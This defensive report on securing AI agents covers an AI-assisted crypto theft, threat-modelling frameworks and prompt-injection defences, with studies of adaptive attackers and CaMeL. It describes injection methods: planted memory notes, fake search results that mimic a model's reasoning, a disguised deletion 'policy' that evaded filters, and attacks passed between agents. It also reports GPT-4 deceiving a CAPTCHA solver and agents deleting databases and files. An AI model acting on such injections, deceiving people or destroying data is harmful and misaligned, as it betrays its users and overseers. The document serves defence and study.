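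On 20 October, the attackers used the compromised computer and one of Binance's internal AI tools to gain control of two wallet developers' systems. Nine days later, they used one developer's computer and the other's stolen credentials to start the theft. They took 233.46 million units of the cryptocurrency XRP in four minutes, then moved on to bitcoin and other currencies. Binance learned of the large transfers from an internal alert, but it had to devise new procedures to withdraw the attackers' authorisations, and the last unauthorised transfer came nearly four hours after the first.

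The attackers stole about $6.3 billion, of which about $2.85 billion had been frozen or intercepted by 3 November. The FBI blamed a North Korean group, and North Korea denied it.

It is not clear what the AI tool did for the attackers. They may have misled it with hostile text, or, since they controlled the engineer's computer, they may have used the tool as he could. A filter for prompt injections might have helped if they used hostile text, but not otherwise.

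Ori Segal, chief executive of the security company Cybore, thinks the only new part of the Binance theft was the company's own AI tool, not any AI the attacker had. The rest involved a poisoned software tool, a fake recruiter, a malicious file, reused credentials and an overly broad permission, and "none of it required a model," he said in The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*.

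Segal is right that people could have done all of this without AI, and North Korean groups have used fake interviews for years. But this doesn't show that the attackers didn't use AI. They might have used a model to research the engineers or write the recruiter's messages, which would have reduced the work without changing the method. Segal had no inside information about Binance, and his company sells software that detects suspicious activity during video calls.

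Segal also pointed out that an employee who suspects a job interview was fake has a reason to keep quiet, because reporting it means admitting to having looked for another job, perhaps on a company laptop. He recommends that employers promise in advance not to punish anyone who reports this. Such a promise takes little effort and could give a security team several more weeks to respond. At Binance, at least four weeks passed between the coding test in September and the theft, though Segal does not suggest that anyone there kept quiet.

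### New attacks or faster ones

The NCSC does not think agents have given attackers new methods. None of the weaknesses it has seen agents exploit are new, and the agents use tools that a typical attacker could already get. Good security practice would prevent "nearly everything" it has seen. These observations fit the NCSC's forecast that by 2027 AI would increase attacks on known flaws that organisations had not fixed. They also fit Anthropic's account of the 2025 campaign, in which only the way the attackers combined ordinary tools was unusual.

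Others see a bigger break with the past. Anthropic urged security teams to assume that "a fundamental change has occurred". *Binance will survive the $6.3 billion hack* (Roberts, 2026) called the theft the start of a "terrifying new era" that AI would make worse. Binance's founder, Changpeng Zhao, also connected AI with the frequency of cryptocurrency thefts, which he put at three or four a day (Ingham, 2026, *Crypto industry hit by three or four hacks a day*). The theft from Binance is poor support for this view, because the company's findings, published after Roberts wrote, describe five months of preparation and mostly old techniques.

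The NCSC's description of the methods seems correct for attackers who run their own agents. But a faster and cheaper version of an old attack can still require a different defence. Suppose the pump firm has a 99 per cent chance of setting up each of its 50 logins correctly. The chance of at least one mistake is then 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 39 per cent. Good practice would have prevented any of these mistakes, and a human attacker might never have found one that remained, but an agent that tries every login will find it. The NCSC also warns that an agent can find in minutes a forgotten key that might once have gone unnoticed for years.

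Faster attacks also require a faster response. If an intruder can gain privileged access within three hours, staff can't leave an evening alert until morning. The FBI therefore recommends that systems automatically revoke compromised credentials and isolate affected machines, and that staff review the decision afterwards. Under this policy, the pump firm would sometimes lock out a buyer who had done nothing wrong, which is a nuisance but usually easy to reverse.

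The NCSC's confidence in good practice is less justified for hijacked agents, because organisations can't patch prompt injection as they would an old server, and criminals are already developing prompt injection tools. The FBI's December notice recommends requiring human validation before any internal system that reads untrusted outside information can start payments, modify records or change settings.

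The pump firm's agent now meets most of this standard, but it still saves notes in its memory without anyone checking them.

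## Threat models for agent deployments

A threat model is a structured account of what an organisation wants to protect, from whom, how it could be attacked and what would stop the attack. An agent's unchecked memory is easy to overlook because reading suppliers' mail and saving notes are both part of the agent's job and are dangerous only in combination.

In this case, the pump firm wants to protect its money, and the threat comes from anyone who can send messages to the purchasing mailbox. A hostile message could plant a note in the agent's memory that the manager has agreed to a higher price for valve housings. The firm could stop the attack by having the ordering software compare every price with the contract. These answers came easily because the attack route was already known. Finding routes that nobody has thought of is much harder, and the available methods differ mainly in where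 they direct the search.

### STRIDE and fixed data flows

The most familiar method is STRIDE, which Microsoft introduced for ordinary software. The name stands for six kinds of threat: spoofing, tampering, repudiation (denying an action afterwards), information disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege. The analyst diagrams the system's processes, data stores, outside parties and the data flows between them, then checks each part of the diagram for each kind of threat.

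*TRACE* (2026) surveys the common methods before proposing its own. It says STRIDE covers conventional components completely and with little effort. But it notes that STRIDE identifies too many threats in a complex diagram, has no built-in way to rank them, and uses six categories that don't capture who is acting or whether anyone authorised the action. That last weakness matters for confused deputies because their permissions are genuine.

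Agents are also hard to represent in the diagram. In conventional purchasing software, a programmer decides where a price notice goes, and the diagram has an arrow for it. The pump firm's agent has eight permissions left, and the model chooses which to use next, so a task of five steps could follow any of 8⁵ = 32,768 sequences. The analyst could draw an arrow from every tool to every tool, since each result enters the context that shapes the next request, but the resulting 64 arrows would not exclude any sequence of tools. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) traces the difficulty to an old distinction between data flow, the movement of information, and control flow, the order in which a program carries out instructions. For an agent the two are "unavoidably intertwined", so the paper treats them as a single "task flow".

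Some researchers have tried to extend STRIDE. *STRIDE-AI* (2026) reinterprets the six categories for AI, so that tampering includes contaminating a model's training data. It also has the analyst mark "probabilistic trust boundaries" on the diagram. *ASTRIDE* (2025) adds a seventh category for attacks specific to agents.

The original method still works well on an agent's scaffolding, where programmers set the paths in advance. *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes* (2026) used it to audit the source code of OpenClaw. At each of three trust boundaries, the audit examined what attacker-controlled data crosses, what privileged operation follows and which component handles the transition. Four of the six categories applied. Tampering had to be split in two because untrusted text can enter the prompt and untrusted data can influence what the tools do.

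### Lists of known attacks

OWASP, a non-profit that ranks software weaknesses, published a list for agents in December 2025. The table gives the list's ten categories and the incidents cited in its announcement, *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025).

| Category | Incident named in the announcement |
|---|---|
| Agent goal hijack | EchoLeak |
| Tool misuse | Amazon Q |
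| Identity and privilege abuse | None |
| Agentic supply chain vulnerabilities | An exploit involving GitHub's MCP server |
| Unexpected code execution | A flaw in AutoGPT, an early agent |
| Memory and context poisoning | An attack on Gemini's memory |
| Insecure inter-agent communication | None |
| Cascading failures | None |
| Human-agent trust exploitation | None |
| Rogue agents | The deleted database at Replit |

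Sotiropoulos and colleagues write that these "are not theoretical risks". Yet the four categories without a named incident all concern identity or relations between parties. Evidence is thin for some of these categories and for failures that spread between agents. Such incidents may also be harder to recognise than a deleted database.

A firm can use a threat category to identify a risk and still not know how to defend against it. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) mapped five documented attacks onto OWASP's older list of risks for language models and found that attacks with the same label needed completely different defences. Five attacks are too few to show how common this is.

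ATLAS, a public knowledge base from the US non-profit MITRE, covers the ways attackers proceed. MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026) sorts techniques under 16 tactics, which are the attacker's aims at different stages:

- *Preparing and getting in:* reconnaissance, resource development, AI model access, AI attack staging and initial access.
- *Working inside the system:* execution, persistence, privilege escalation, defence evasion, credential access, discovery, lateral movement (from one system to another), and command and control.
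- *Reaching the goal:* collection, exfiltration (getting data out) and impact.

The entries also list which kinds of AI system each technique applies to and whether it is only feasible, has been demonstrated, or has already been used in real attacks. This information would help the pump firm decide which techniques to deal with first.

In May 2026, the Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies recommended ATLAS and OWASP's work for threat modelling, but warned that ATLAS and the older OWASP list focus on weaknesses in language models and may miss attacks unique to agents. ATLAS has been filling this gap. Zenity, a security company, helped add the first 14 techniques and sub-techniques aimed at agents, and MITRE's *Updates* (2025) lists several, such as stealing data through an agent's tool calls. Cunningham and Dotter (2026), in *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with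 CTID and Industry*, count more than 45 new techniques and sub-techniques from MITRE's project with industry, and report that MITRE now updates ATLAS monthly. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense (2026), which is part of MITRE, has also mapped attacks on OpenClaw to find "chokepoint" techniques that attackers rely on, because blocking one could stop several attacks.

ATLAS defines all 16 of its tactics by what "the adversary" is doing, so it is little help with an accident like the one at PocketOS, where there was no adversary.

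### Layers and risk groups

*Agentic AI Threat Modeling Framework* (Huang, 2025) presents MAESTRO, a Cloud Security Alliance framework that organises the search for threats by component. MAESTRO divides an agent system into seven layers: foundation models, data operations, agent frameworks, deployment and infrastructure, evaluation and observability, security and compliance, and the agent ecosystem, where agents interact with users, businesses and other agents.

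The analyst lists the threats in each layer, then looks for attacks that cross layers. In one of Huang's examples, an attacker breaks into the infrastructure and plants false data in the agent's data store, which corrupts the next version of the model. Finally, the analyst ranks the threats by likelihood and impact, plans countermeasures, and keeps monitoring. *Securing Agentic AI* (2025) applies MAESTRO to an agent that monitors computer networks.

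The five countries' cyber agencies sort risks by cause instead:

- *Privilege:* an agent has more access than it needs, as in their procurement scenario.
- *Design and configuration:* the organisation sets the system up insecurely, for example by checking permissions only at start-up.
- *Behaviour:* the agent acts in a way nobody intended. An agent told to maximise uptime might disable security updates because they require a restart.
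- *Structure:* the connections between agents, tools and the outside world let failures spread.
- *Accountability:* nobody can establish why something happened. If several agents together approve a wrong payment, the logs may be too scattered to show which of them made the mistake.

One incident can belong to several risk groups. In the agencies' example of a behaviour risk, an insider asks an update agent to install a patch and "clean up the firewall logs". The agent does both, although the insider is not in the privileged IT group. This is also a privilege risk, since the agent could not have deleted the logs without write access.

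Abuadbba and colleagues at Australia's science agency CSIRO and the University of New South Wales modelled the 4C framework on human society. They illustrate its four layers with a team of agents that responds to security incidents. Core is the system that the agents run on, where an attacker might plant a false note saying that an infected machine has already been isolated. Connection covers communication and trust, which an impostor might exploit by posing as the agent that approves drastic steps. Cognition covers beliefs and goals, which can go wrong when an agent tries to close the ticket instead of resolving the incident. Compliance covers law, policy and responsibility, and it fails when, for example, nobody can reconstruct who authorised an action.

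### Unsafe control actions

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a safety engineering method that does not start from attackers. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology developed it for accidents in which every component works as designed but the components interact badly. The handovers between groups in the coal mines were a similar problem.

The analyst first identifies the losses to prevent and the hazards, which are system states that could lead to those losses. The analyst then draws a diagram showing who controls what and what feedback each controller receives. The next steps are to identify unsafe control actions, work out how each could happen and write constraints to prevent them. Controllers can be people, software or models, so a manager and an agent belong in the same diagram.

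*Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) adapts the method to an agent that resolves calendar conflicts. In its example, a user books treatment for a sexually transmitted disease at the time of a work meeting, and the agent moves the meeting and mentions the treatment in its email to colleagues. No attacker is involved, and the calendar and mail tools both work correctly. The team derived requirements from what each person wants from the system, such as privacy for the user and prompt notice for the colleagues, and turned them into precise rules about which data may reach which tool. An automated search of a formal model found leaks without the rules and none with them, but it covered only sequences of limited length. The team had yet to build the software that would enforce the rules.

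Other applications look at oversight. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) warns that actions with the wrong timing or duration may be especially hard to prevent, because an AI system can act faster than the people controlling it. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) derives the constraint that safeguards must always match the capabilities of the deployed model. If the model's capabilities exceed the safeguards, the system must detect this and either strengthen the safeguards or restrict the model. The pump firm could easily violate this constraint without changing anything itself, since another company decides when to update the model the firm uses.

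*Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applied STPA to a safety-analysis tool that itself uses a language model. The hazards it found included unlogged model calls and a report being emailed while errors remained unresolved.

STPA's main drawback is the work it takes. *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (2025) estimates that a small system with five components and 20 control actions can produce 80 unsafe control actions and 320 scenarios. The pump firm might therefore begin with only the manager's approval of an order, which commits money. The table uses the checklist in *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025).

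| What could be wrong with the action | The manager's approval |
|---|---|
| Absent | She is on a flight, and the firm runs out of housings while a genuine order waits |
| Incorrect | She approves a false price because the summary says she agreed to it last month |
| Mistimed | She approves a quotation the day after it expires |
| In the wrong sequence | She approves before a buyer has compared the price with the contract |
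| Prolonged | Her standing approval for small orders continues after the contract ends |
| Stopped early | She withdraws a standing approval when only half of a matching set of parts is on order |

None of these needs an attacker. The false price could come from a hostile message, a supplier's typing error or the agent's own mistake. The next step is to ask why the manager would approve it. She may have less time for each request because a supplier switched to weekly invoices, and the summary may not show where the price came from. In that case, a change in the environment has weakened a social safeguard. A technical constraint can compensate by requiring the ordering tool to reject any price above the contract's limit unless a buyer has entered an exception. This constraint works regardless of where the false price came from.

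### Three methods applied to the procurement agent

The next table compares MAESTRO, 4C and STPA on the whole deployment. The entries cover only what each method's own categories or steps would lead an analyst to look for, since a skilled analyst could find more with any of the three.

| Subsystem | MAESTRO | 4C | STPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social | Finds staff who rely on the agent too much because its description overstates its abilities. Misses the manager's growing workload. | Finds tired staff, unclear responsibility and rules that exist only on paper. Misses which approval is likely to fail, and when. | Finds approvals that are late, premature or based on bad information. Misses the buyer's private script if nobody knows to draw it. |
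| Technical | Finds a corrupted memory, compromised libraries and falsified logs. Misses the risk in an order that no permitted action can fill. | Finds a poisoned memory, excessive permissions and an agent that cares only about placing the order. Misses most specific software flaws. | Finds the missing price check in the ordering tool. Misses malicious skills and hidden instructions unless the analyst already knows about them. |
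| Environment | Finds impostor agents, rigged marketplaces and attacks through suppliers' software. Misses an honest supplier's switch to weekly invoices. | Finds deceptive agents at other firms and legal duties. Misses two suppliers' dependence on the same model. | Finds the effects of late deliveries and new invoice schedules. Misses whatever lies beyond the edge of the diagram. |

MAESTRO is most useful for analyzing technical attacks, and STPA for analyzing ordinary work that goes wrong. 4C has the widest coverage, but the analyst has to work out the details.

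### Do system-centred methods overlook people and institutions?

Abuadbba and colleagues argue that most security work treats agents as software and so risks missing harm that arises through interaction. They cite a test in which GPT-4 pretended to be visually impaired to persuade a person to solve a CAPTCHA. They also argue that technical controls alone cannot make agents trustworthy. Their paper does not test either claim, but two later studies provide some evidence.

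*Emerging Challenges in Threat Modeling for GenAI-Augmented Systems* (Díaz Ferreyra, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) applied three threat modeling methods designed for AI to a small company's system that reads customers' email and writes market reports. Nine of the ten categories in OWASP's list of security risks for language models applied to the system. All three methods missed five of the nine, including supply chain weaknesses and "excessive agency", which means giving a model too much freedom to act. Seven members of the company's development team, who had read a report of the results but had not used the methods themselves, rated the methods lowest on finding socio-technical threats.

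In *Beyond the Mandate*, Aviv, Gandh and colleagues (2026) studied a Google protocol that lets shopping agents make payments. They used MAESTRO to compile 48 threats, then ran an automated version of STRIDE on the same protocol. STRIDE identified 32 of the 48, at least in part, and no threats that were missing from the MAESTRO catalogue. It missed four of the seven accountability threats (57 per cent) and 12 of the other 41 (29 per cent), but with only seven accountability threats, this difference could be due to chance. The comparison was also uneven, because the researchers compiled the MAESTRO catalogue themselves but used only one automated STRIDE run for each of five system designs.

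One demonstration shows that a purchase can go wrong even when no component is broken. A user asks for a camera costing no more than $50. The merchant claims in its text that the purchase needs "headroom", an agent that should object has had its instructions loosened, and the user approves a limit of $80. The merchant then charges $80, and every digital signature is valid.

Abuadbba and colleagues' criticism seems right about institutions but only partly right about interaction. OWASP's agent list has categories for communication between agents and for misplaced human trust, and MAESTRO has a layer for the agent ecosystem. Institutions get much less attention. MAESTRO's security and compliance layer, for example, mostly lists threats to AI security tools rather than failures in how an organisation assigns responsibility.

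Some of the omissions also come from how the diagram is drawn rather than from the method. A STRIDE diagram can include outside parties, so an analyst who added the person solving the CAPTCHA could classify GPT-4's lie as spoofing. But STRIDE's six categories would not lead the analyst to ask whether the pump firm's manager has time to read what she approves.

The problem with broad frameworks is that it is hard to tell whether they work. Abuadbba and colleagues call 4C conceptual and say it still needs metrics, benchmarks and tools. Its layers also overlap. They place the Replit database deletion under Cognition, but put a similar accident, in which Google's Gemini CLI coding assistant destroyed a user's files, under Compliance. OWASP classifies the Replit case under rogue agents. If specialists can reasonably put similar accidents in different categories, the number of threats in each category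 is a poor measure of how safe a deployment is.

Measurement is easier once the threats are specific. Aviv and colleagues asked eight specialists to rate 25 threats from their list, and the severity levels matched the original ones in 111 of 120 ratings. This shows that people can agree on how serious a given threat is, but it doesn't show that different teams would find the same threats.

No published study seems to compare OWASP's agent list, ATLAS, MAESTRO, 4C and STPA on the same working deployment. The study by Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues comes closest, but it tested none of these methods. The standard it used for scoring also barely covers people or institutions, so a method that found such threats would have gained almost no credit. A better test would give several teams the same deployment with known faults in all three subsystems, then measure how many faults each team found and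 how long it took.

Until someone runs such a test, the pump firm has to choose mainly by how much work each method takes. It could apply STRIDE to the scaffolding, check OWASP's list for threats it missed, and save STPA for the few actions that commit money. It should repeat the exercise whenever it adds a tool or another agent begins to rely on this one, because either change adds attack routes missing from the old diagram.

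## Technical limits on what a misled agent can do

Once the pump firm knows how hostile text could reach its agent, it has two ways to respond. It can choose a model that is harder to mislead, or arrange the software around the model so that a misled model can do little. The expected loss from an attack is roughly

p × d

where p is the chance that the attacker misleads the model and d is the damage that follows. Halving either one halves the loss. But an attacker can raise p by trying again or writing better text, whereas d depends mostly on permissions and checks that the firm controls.

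### Training a model to rank its instructions

Developers try to lower p through training. In *The Instruction Hierarchy*, Wallace, Xiao and colleagues (2024) trained OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo to rank the developer's standing instructions above the user's messages, and both above tool results. The model should follow a lower-ranking instruction that fits the higher-ranking ones, such as a customer's request that a car-sales assistant answer in Spanish. It should ignore or refuse one that conflicts with them.

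The team had another model hide instructions in web search results, then trained GPT-3.5 Turbo to answer as if the hidden text were not there. Resistance to attempts to extract the developer's instructions improved by 63 per cent, though the model also began to refuse some harmless requests. The team treated every instruction in tool results as one to ignore. That rule would not suit the procurement agent, because a supplier may reasonably ask it to quote a new reference number on future orders.

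The ranking also depends on whether the scaffolding labels each piece of text correctly. *When Context Gets Root* (2026) points out that training gives more influence to any text with a privileged label, so training can make a labelling mistake more harmful.

OpenAI has since automated the attacker. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo et al., 2026) describes training an attacking model against a group of defending models. The attacker was rewarded when an injection worked, and a defender when it resisted and finished its original task. The attacker found working injections against every earlier model in the GPT-5 series. In one case, a fake search result imitated the defender's own reasoning, and the defender accepted the planted conclusion and sent out simulated private data. OpenAI used the attacker to train GPT-5.6, its most injection-resistant model at the time, but the paper still describes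 robustness as "far from solved".

### Filters and adaptive attackers

An injection filter is usually a small separate model that reads incoming text and blocks whatever resembles an attack. Developers can add one without retraining the agent's model.

Filters and similar defences often appear to work very well when tested against a fixed list of old attacks. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 defences against attackers who adapted to each one. The attacking programs wrote candidate texts, tried them on the defended model, then kept and revised the most promising ones. Some programs searched with the help of a language model, while others trained an attacking model by trial and error. More than 500 people also attacked some of the defences in a competition.

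| Defence | Method | Success of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching | Mark which text to trust, or repeat the user's request after the untrusted text | Over 95% |
| RPO | Add a protective prompt | 96–98% |
| Circuit Breakers, StruQ | Train the model on known attacks | 100% |
| MetaSecAlign | Train the model on known attacks | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Filter | Over 90% |
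| PIGuard | Filter | 71% |
| Data Sentinel | Check whether the text stops a model from repeating a secret key | Bypassed in every case |
| MELON | Run the agent again without the user's request and compare its tool calls | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knew the method |

Of the 12 defences, RPO and Circuit Breakers are meant to stop users from getting past a model's safety training, and the others are meant to stop prompt injection. The original papers for most of the 12 reported attack success rates near zero. Fixed attacks on MetaSecAlign, for example, had succeeded 2 per cent of the time.

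One note that got past a filter described an invented company policy requiring anyone who rescheduled a meeting to delete a certain temporary file. It read like ordinary office business, so a filter strict enough to catch it would also block many genuine messages.

The attackers had plenty of computing power and, when attacking filters, could see how confident the filter was in each decision. A stranger writing to the pump firm would not see that score. The results show that none of these defences is guaranteed to work, but they do not show that nine in ten real attacks would succeed. Nasr and colleagues still consider filters useful against crude attacks.

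*AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) gave the attacker much less help. The attacker learned only whether an injection had worked, and had six rounds to improve it. Its success rate against PIGuard still rose from zero to 28 per cent on GPT-4o-mini, but to only 4.6 per cent on the more resistant Gemini 2.5 Flash. PIGuard and Protect AI's filter also reduced the number of ordinary tasks the agent completed by a quarter to a half, because they removed harmless text that it needed.

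Attacks succeeded most often when the user's request left the most unspecified. With PIGuard on GPT-4o-mini, they succeeded 17 per cent of the time when the user named the action and all its details, but 54 per cent when the user left the action itself to outside text, as in a request to do everything on a to-do list at a web address. The attacker can then write the injection as another item on the list, so it doesn't have to look like an order.

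### The latest models against the latest attackers

*Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which 16 attacking agents shared notes and had up to 320 attempts per scenario. The attackers had to make the target model call a tool unrelated to its task, such as a health tracker during a tutoring booking. Most of these calls were harmless, so the target could not pass just by recognising dangerous ones. The table shows the share of 100 scenarios in which the target resisted.

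| Target | 150 attempts by Gemini 3.8 Flash | 150 attempts by Gemini 4 Argon | 320 attempts by Gemini 4 Argon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 100% | 87% | 66% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 73% | 34% | 10% |
| Kimi K3 | 7% | 5% | 1% |

Training has clearly helped, since Gemini 4 Argon resisted attacks far better than its predecessor. But Gemini 3.8 Flash's resistance fell by more than half when only the attacker changed. A firm that tested its model last year may now have less protection, even though it has changed nothing.

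The researchers had switched off Google's defences outside the model. In a separate test with those defences on, a version of the attack succeeded in 6 of 80 scenarios on Gemini 3.6 Flash within 25 attempts. The two tests used different tasks and attackers, so comparing them doesn't measure how much protection the outside defences add.

A failed attack can also be misleading. In tests of the training method described in *RAISED* (2026), an automated attacker usually never had a first success to learn from, so the researchers rightly did not count its failures as evidence of resistance.

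### CaMeL and the procurement agent

*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025) introduced CaMeL, which lowers d instead of p. CaMeL uses Simon Willison's idea of dividing the work between two models. A privileged model plans the task without seeing untrusted data, while a quarantined model reads that data but cannot call the agent's tools (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, 2026).

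At the pump firm, CaMeL could handle a price notice like this:

1. *Plan.* The manager asks the agent to find the new price in the supplier's notice, compare it with the contract and, if the contract allows it, draft an order for 400 housings. The privileged model reads her request and the tool descriptions, but not the notice, and writes a short program that carries out these steps.
2. *Read.* The program fetches the notice and passes it to the quarantined model, which returns one number, the new price.
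3. *Label.* The interpreter, which is the ordinary software that runs the program, records where each value came from and who may receive it.
4. *Check.* Before each tool call, the interpreter compares the labels on the inputs with the firm's policy for that tool, and blocks the call if they don't match.

If the notice also contains an instruction to send payments to a new bank account, only the quarantined model reads it. The program already exists by then and has no step that changes bank details.

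Tracking labels in this way is called information-flow control. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, use two labels in their simplest examples, U for untrusted and S for secret. A value computed from a and b carries the labels of both:

L(result) = L(a) ∪ L(b)

The supplier's price has the label U and the contract's terms have the label S, so a summary that draws on both carries both labels. The firm could then forbid data labeled S in web searches and data labeled U in the account number of a payment. CaMeL's labels are more detailed and allow finer rules, but *SPA* (2026) notes that CaMeL's protection then depends on somebody writing a correct policy for each tool.

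The quarantined model can still make mistakes or be misled. A hostile notice might get it to return €26.25, the most the contract allows, instead of the true price of €26. The order would pass the check and the firm would overpay by €100, a much smaller loss than paying €10,400 to a thief.

Labels could also protect the agent's memory if the firm stored them with each note. A note taken from a supplier's email would still carry the label U weeks later, and the ordering tool could reject it as proof of the manager's agreement.

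CaMeL makes its plan from a trusted request, but suppliers' emails normally trigger the firm's procurement agent, so the firm would have to write a standing request for each kind of email it expects.

### What CaMeL costs

AgentDojo, a common benchmark for these defences, has 97 ordinary tasks in simulated office, banking, chat and travel applications, and 629 cases in which an attacker interferes. When *SecureClaw* (2026) reran an adapted version of CaMeL on all of them, no attack succeeded, but CaMeL completed only 29 of the 97 ordinary tasks (30 per cent). Without a defence, four of the five models that Peters-Gill and colleagues tested completed 73 to 89 per cent of the same tasks. The two studies used different set-ups, so CaMeL may not account for the whole gap.

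Other experiments separate the effect of planning in advance from that of the policies. On AssetOpsBench, a set of industrial maintenance tasks, Peters-Gill and colleagues ran the same five models with and without CaMeL, leaving its policies off. CaMeL lowered the completion rate by 21.6 percentage points on average, but by only 13.4 points for the two strongest models. Most failures happened because the program could not adapt to what it found. The pump firm's program, for example, might have no step for handling a notice that the firm's valve housing was discontinued, with a suggested replacement.

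Garby and colleagues measured the effect of CaMeL's policies in 48 runs of AgentDojo's banking tasks. CaMeL completed 32 or 34 of them with the policies off, depending on the model, and 18 with them on. With the policies on, no attack succeeded in any attack run that completed. Planning in advance should stop many of the attacks by itself, because in 97 of the 144 combinations of task and attack, the attacker needed an action that the plan would never include.

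### What CaMeL does not stop

Some tasks require the agent to follow instructions in an outside document, such as an invoice, and labels can't show whether that document is forged, only that it came from outside. Garby and colleagues built an agent, Randori, on a system whose label tracking they had proved correct. Randori completed between 31 and 36 of the 48 banking runs and resisted all but two of 1,296 attacks. In both failures, the user had asked the agent to read a file and pay as instructed, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents.

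An attacker can also influence which of the planned steps the agent takes. If the program tries a second supplier when the first is out of stock, a false stock notice sends the order there. A policy that checks one tool call at a time has further limits. For instance, *CaMeLoT* (2026) notes that CaMeL has no natural way to express a requirement that something must eventually happen, such as notifying the manager of every price rise.

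The tracking also has gaps. CaMeL's interpreter updates a variable's label only when the program changes that variable, so a program can leak a secret by leaving a variable unchanged. Garby and colleagues found this by studying the interpreter, and their proofs rule out this sort of error in their own system.

Separately protected agents can still pass an attack to each other. Peters-Gill and colleagues asked three CaMeL agents to send a summary of job applicants to a colleague. A hostile instruction in the applicant database passed through the first two agents as data, without affecting their plans. The coordinating agent then pasted the summary into its request to the notification agent, which treated the whole request as trusted and so also emailed the applicants' details to an outsider. The pump firm would have the same problem if its procurement agent copied a supplier's words into a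 request to the accounts agent.

Multi-CaMeL, an extension of CaMeL, sends instructions and data between agents separately, and its interpreter rejects any instruction that contains tool results. On a version of AgentDojo for several agents, attacks succeeded 12.9 per cent of the time without CaMeL, 0.2 per cent when CaMeL protected each agent separately, and never with multi-CaMeL. However, GPT-5.5 resisted all 949 attacks without CaMeL, so the attacks were too weak to test the newer models properly. Multi-CaMeL's design, which keeps tool results out of instructions, is a better reason to trust it than these results.

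Agents that work by looking at a screen are harder to protect. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) adapted the approach to them, but the defended agent used 1.88 times as many tokens as an undefended one. Attackers could still change what the agent saw, and one attack that altered the pixels on the screen got past even the strictest checks.

### Simpler rules

A firm can apply some of the same ideas without a special interpreter. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) says that within one session, an agent without supervision should have no more than two of these three properties:

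- *A:* it processes untrusted inputs.
- *B:* it has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- *C:* it can change something or communicate with the outside world.

For an assistant that manages email, Meta suggests accepting mail only from trusted senders, keeping private data away from the assistant, or having a person check each draft to an unfamiliar recipient. An agent's configuration may also change partway through a session. For example, the agent could search the internet first, then permanently lose its outside connection before it opens any internal files.

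The procurement agent has all three properties, because it reads suppliers' mail, consults contracts and sends orders. Meta's rule would allow this only with supervision. The manager's approval provides that for orders and payments, but saving a note also counts as a change, and nobody approves the agent's notes. Planted notes carry over between sessions, so the firm should treat the memory as an untrusted input too.

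*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025) starts from the principle that once an agent has read untrusted input, that input must not be able to trigger any action with harmful side effects. The paper's patterns achieve this by limiting which tasks an agent can perform.

The pump firm could split reading and acting between two agents. The first would read the mail and fill in a form with the supplier's number, the part number, the new price and the date. The second, which would never see the mail, would use the form to check the contract and draft the order. The form should accept only numbers, dates and choices from a list, because a comment box would let the attacker's text reach the second agent.

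Information-flow control also blocks less useful work when only particular agents have sensitive tools, according to *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026). But more agents mean more connections to monitor. If every agent can talk to every other, four agents have six connections and eight have 28.

Three other measures limit the damage after a model has been misled or a key stolen:

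- *Sandboxing.* Meta's example of a research assistant runs its browser in an isolated environment with no saved logins, so a hostile page finds little to steal. A sandbox does not protect strangers if its internet connection is open, as the AI Security Institute's tests showed.
- *Short-lived credentials.* These limit what a thief can do with a stolen key, but a misled agent still has a valid one. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) warns that a valid credential does not establish which actions its holder may take.
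- *Reversible actions.* The pump firm could hold each payment until the evening, much as Railway now delays deletions by 48 hours. This helps only if somebody notices the mistake in time. It cannot recall a contract that the agent has already sent to a competitor, so the firm should block leaks outright and save delays for actions it can undo.

### Do general-purpose agents need the forbidden combinations?

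One objection to these rules is that they forbid what makes an agent useful. A personal assistant that reads strangers' messages, has access to its user's private information and acts on the user's behalf has all three of the properties in Meta's rule by design. Meta concedes that some of the most popular uses will be hard to fit into its rule, especially background work that a request for approval would interrupt.

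Good evidence supports this objection. Garby and colleagues cite another team's finding that many of AgentDojo's chat tasks require data flows that no secure policy would allow. The *AutoDojo* tests showed that the most open-ended requests are also the most dangerous. The *Design Patterns* paper concedes that general-purpose agents built on current language models probably cannot offer reliable guarantees.

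Defences differ widely in how much they reduce an agent's ability to complete ordinary tasks. In *AutoDojo*, CaMeL gave the best protection overall but reduced task completion the most on four of five models. Progent, which restricts an agent to the tools that the user's request seems to need, and ROPE, which checks where sensitive inputs came from, each lowered it by at most 7 percentage points. Attacks on either succeeded no more than 11 per cent of the time, however open-ended the request. Some of the *AutoDojo* researchers also developed ROPE, so its result needs independent confirmation.

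Many organisations also don't need a general-purpose agent for most jobs. If 95 of every 100 price notices fit the pump firm's form, the agents can handle those and a buyer can read the other five. The firm loses some convenience, but its purchasing department doesn't need an agent that can do anything a supplier's email suggests. A personal assistant's job is broader, so its user has to accept more risk, give up some uses or approve more of its actions.

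## Human approval and its limits

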